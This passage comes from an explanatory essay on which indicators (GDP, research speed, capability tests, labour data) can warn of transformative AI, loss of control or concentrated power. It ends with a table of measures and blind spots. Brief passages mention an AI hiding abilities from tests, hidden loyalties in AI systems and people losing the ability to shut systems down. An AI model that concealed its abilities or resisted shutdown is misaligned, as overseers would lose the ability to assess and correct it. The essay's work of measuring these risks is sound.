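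Those problems affect most social indicators, and a panel could reduce them by scoring each condition separately every year and publishing its reasons. The timing is harder to fix, because the conditions apply to the period before the first potential point of no return, and nobody knows when that will be. The state of the world in 2026 matters a great deal if that point comes in 2027, but hardly at all if it comes in 2040. The conditions are therefore useful for checking how well placed people are to respond to AI, but they can't be used to settle a bet or to work out how much time a government has.

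### Measuring research and dangerous abilities directly

If the main fear is that AI research will speed up before the economy does, people could measure the research directly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

That share could mean very different things because, as with total output, the effect depends on what the displaced workers do next. In a model Clancy describes, automating 90% of research tasks could speed up progress tenfold if the researchers move to the remaining tasks, or not at all if they stop doing research. A more informative measure would be how quickly new models reach a given ability with a given amount of computing power, although that wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

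Outsiders also can't see most of this research. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share figures that might help competitors or attract regulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of AI's ability to improve itself use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They ran their own first tests of open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a whole research team, but weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because a lot of AI research is checkable work, such as making code run faster.

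Even a perfect measure of research speed would miss some dangers, such as a president using obedient AI to seize power without any speed-up in research. Tests of dangerous abilities measure that kind of risk more directly. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before a company starts to sell it.

These tests can reveal a danger years before it affects output, but they become outdated quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. By December, two models had broken into the UK government's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for or that an AI hides.

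Tests can exaggerate danger too. In Erdil's example, the British government before the Second World War expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks. By his account, there were fewer than that in the whole six years of the war. Bombers were easy to shoot down by day and inaccurate by night, and firefighters limited the damage. But Patel pointed out that one night of firebombing in Tokyo killed 84,000 people. Bombing could therefore do as much damage as officials had feared, but much later than they expected.

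Another option is to measure the AI industry separately. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports an estimate that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold, although the change is hard to see in total GDP. At that rate, an industry worth $1 billion would be larger than the whole American economy within four years, so the rate can't last. An industry index gives an earlier signal than GDP, but it doesn't measure how other industries use AI or who controls it.

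### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

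Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose AI cuts discovery from five years to one, while trials and approval take eight. A new drug then reaches patients after nine years instead of 13, and the extra drugs add nothing to sales until then. If regulators later find a safe way to halve the time for trials and approval, drugs arrive four years sooner and output rises sooner, even if AI hasn't improved.

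If they are right, growth figures measure how quickly institutions change at least as much as what AI can do. Two countries with the same AI could grow at very different rates. Growth might stay normal while AI became far more capable, then rise because of a reform. Growth would still be just as useful for judging whether patients and customers are benefiting, but people couldn't use it to work out how capable AI is or how close it is to being dangerous.

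Kapoor and colleagues propose testing AI on long, open-ended tasks and measuring specific benefits and harms, rather than relying on growth figures. They also want to make society more resilient, because they see aligning AI as only one of several defences that people need. Their position, though often taken as reassuring, gives people who worry about control a reason to look beyond growth figures for warnings. If institutions delay AI's economic effects by ten years, AI could become dangerous during those years while growth still looks normal.

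### Fast growth and normal growth as evidence

Fast growth is good evidence that AI has transformed the economy, because almost nothing else could plausibly keep world growth at 9% for several years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has become transformative, and that such growth would follow in 30% of the cases where it has and 0.5% of the cases where it hasn't. Observing that growth should raise their estimate from 20% to about 94%, but it wouldn't show whether people were in control.

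Normal growth is much weaker evidence in the other direction. It can continue even while technology changes a lot. Clancy notes that electricity, chemicals and computers radically changed how people live, yet American growth per person stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century. His explanation is that people automated work steadily while new ideas became harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and inventing becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth doesn't change, even though machines would be doing half of the original tasks after about 70 years.

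How much normal growth should reassure someone that AI can't yet bring about a point of no return depends on what they already believe. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that it already can. Both also think that if it can't, there is a 95% chance that growth would look normal. The first agrees with Kokotajlo and thinks growth would have a 70% chance of looking normal even if AI did have this ability. The second agrees with Christiano and thinks the chance would be only 15%. After observing normal growth, the first person's estimate that AI has the ability falls from 10% to about 7.6%, while the second's falls to about 1.7%. Normal growth can't settle their dispute, because how strong it is as evidence depends on which of them is right.

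### Matching measures to questions

Governments can often wait for economic data before they change labour policy, since unemployment and falling wages show where people need help. But Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start preparing these before the data arrives. GDP is the wrong measure for this purpose. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* uses the example of computers replacing typists, which would have shown up in employment by occupation while GDP could have grown normally throughout.

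Concentration of power also needs its own measures, because counting the companies that sell AI models can miss power held outside the market. Nadella expects several companies to share the market for AI models, because large customers want more than one supplier and open-source models will compete with closed ones. Even if he is right, one company might have a much better model that it hasn't released, or one official might command all of a country's military AI.

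| Question | Suitable measures | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Are living standards rising? | Output per person; typical incomes after inflation; health | Free services; whether people keep any influence over how governments and companies treat them |
| Does labour policy need to change? | Employment, hiring and pay by occupation and age; labour's share of income | Sudden job losses that come before help is ready; causes other than AI |
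| Could people lose control? | Tests of unreleased models for hacking, deception and persuasion; serious incidents; whether people can still shut systems down | Untested or hidden abilities; differences between tests and real conditions; the date of the point of no return |
| Is power becoming concentrated? | Who controls computing power, the best unreleased models and military AI; whether courts and legislatures can overrule them | Secret projects; hidden loyalties in AI systems; legal powers that nobody can use in practice |
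| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Time and computing power needed to reach a given ability; comparisons of research with and without AI | Private company data; the effect of extra computing power; dangers that need no further research |
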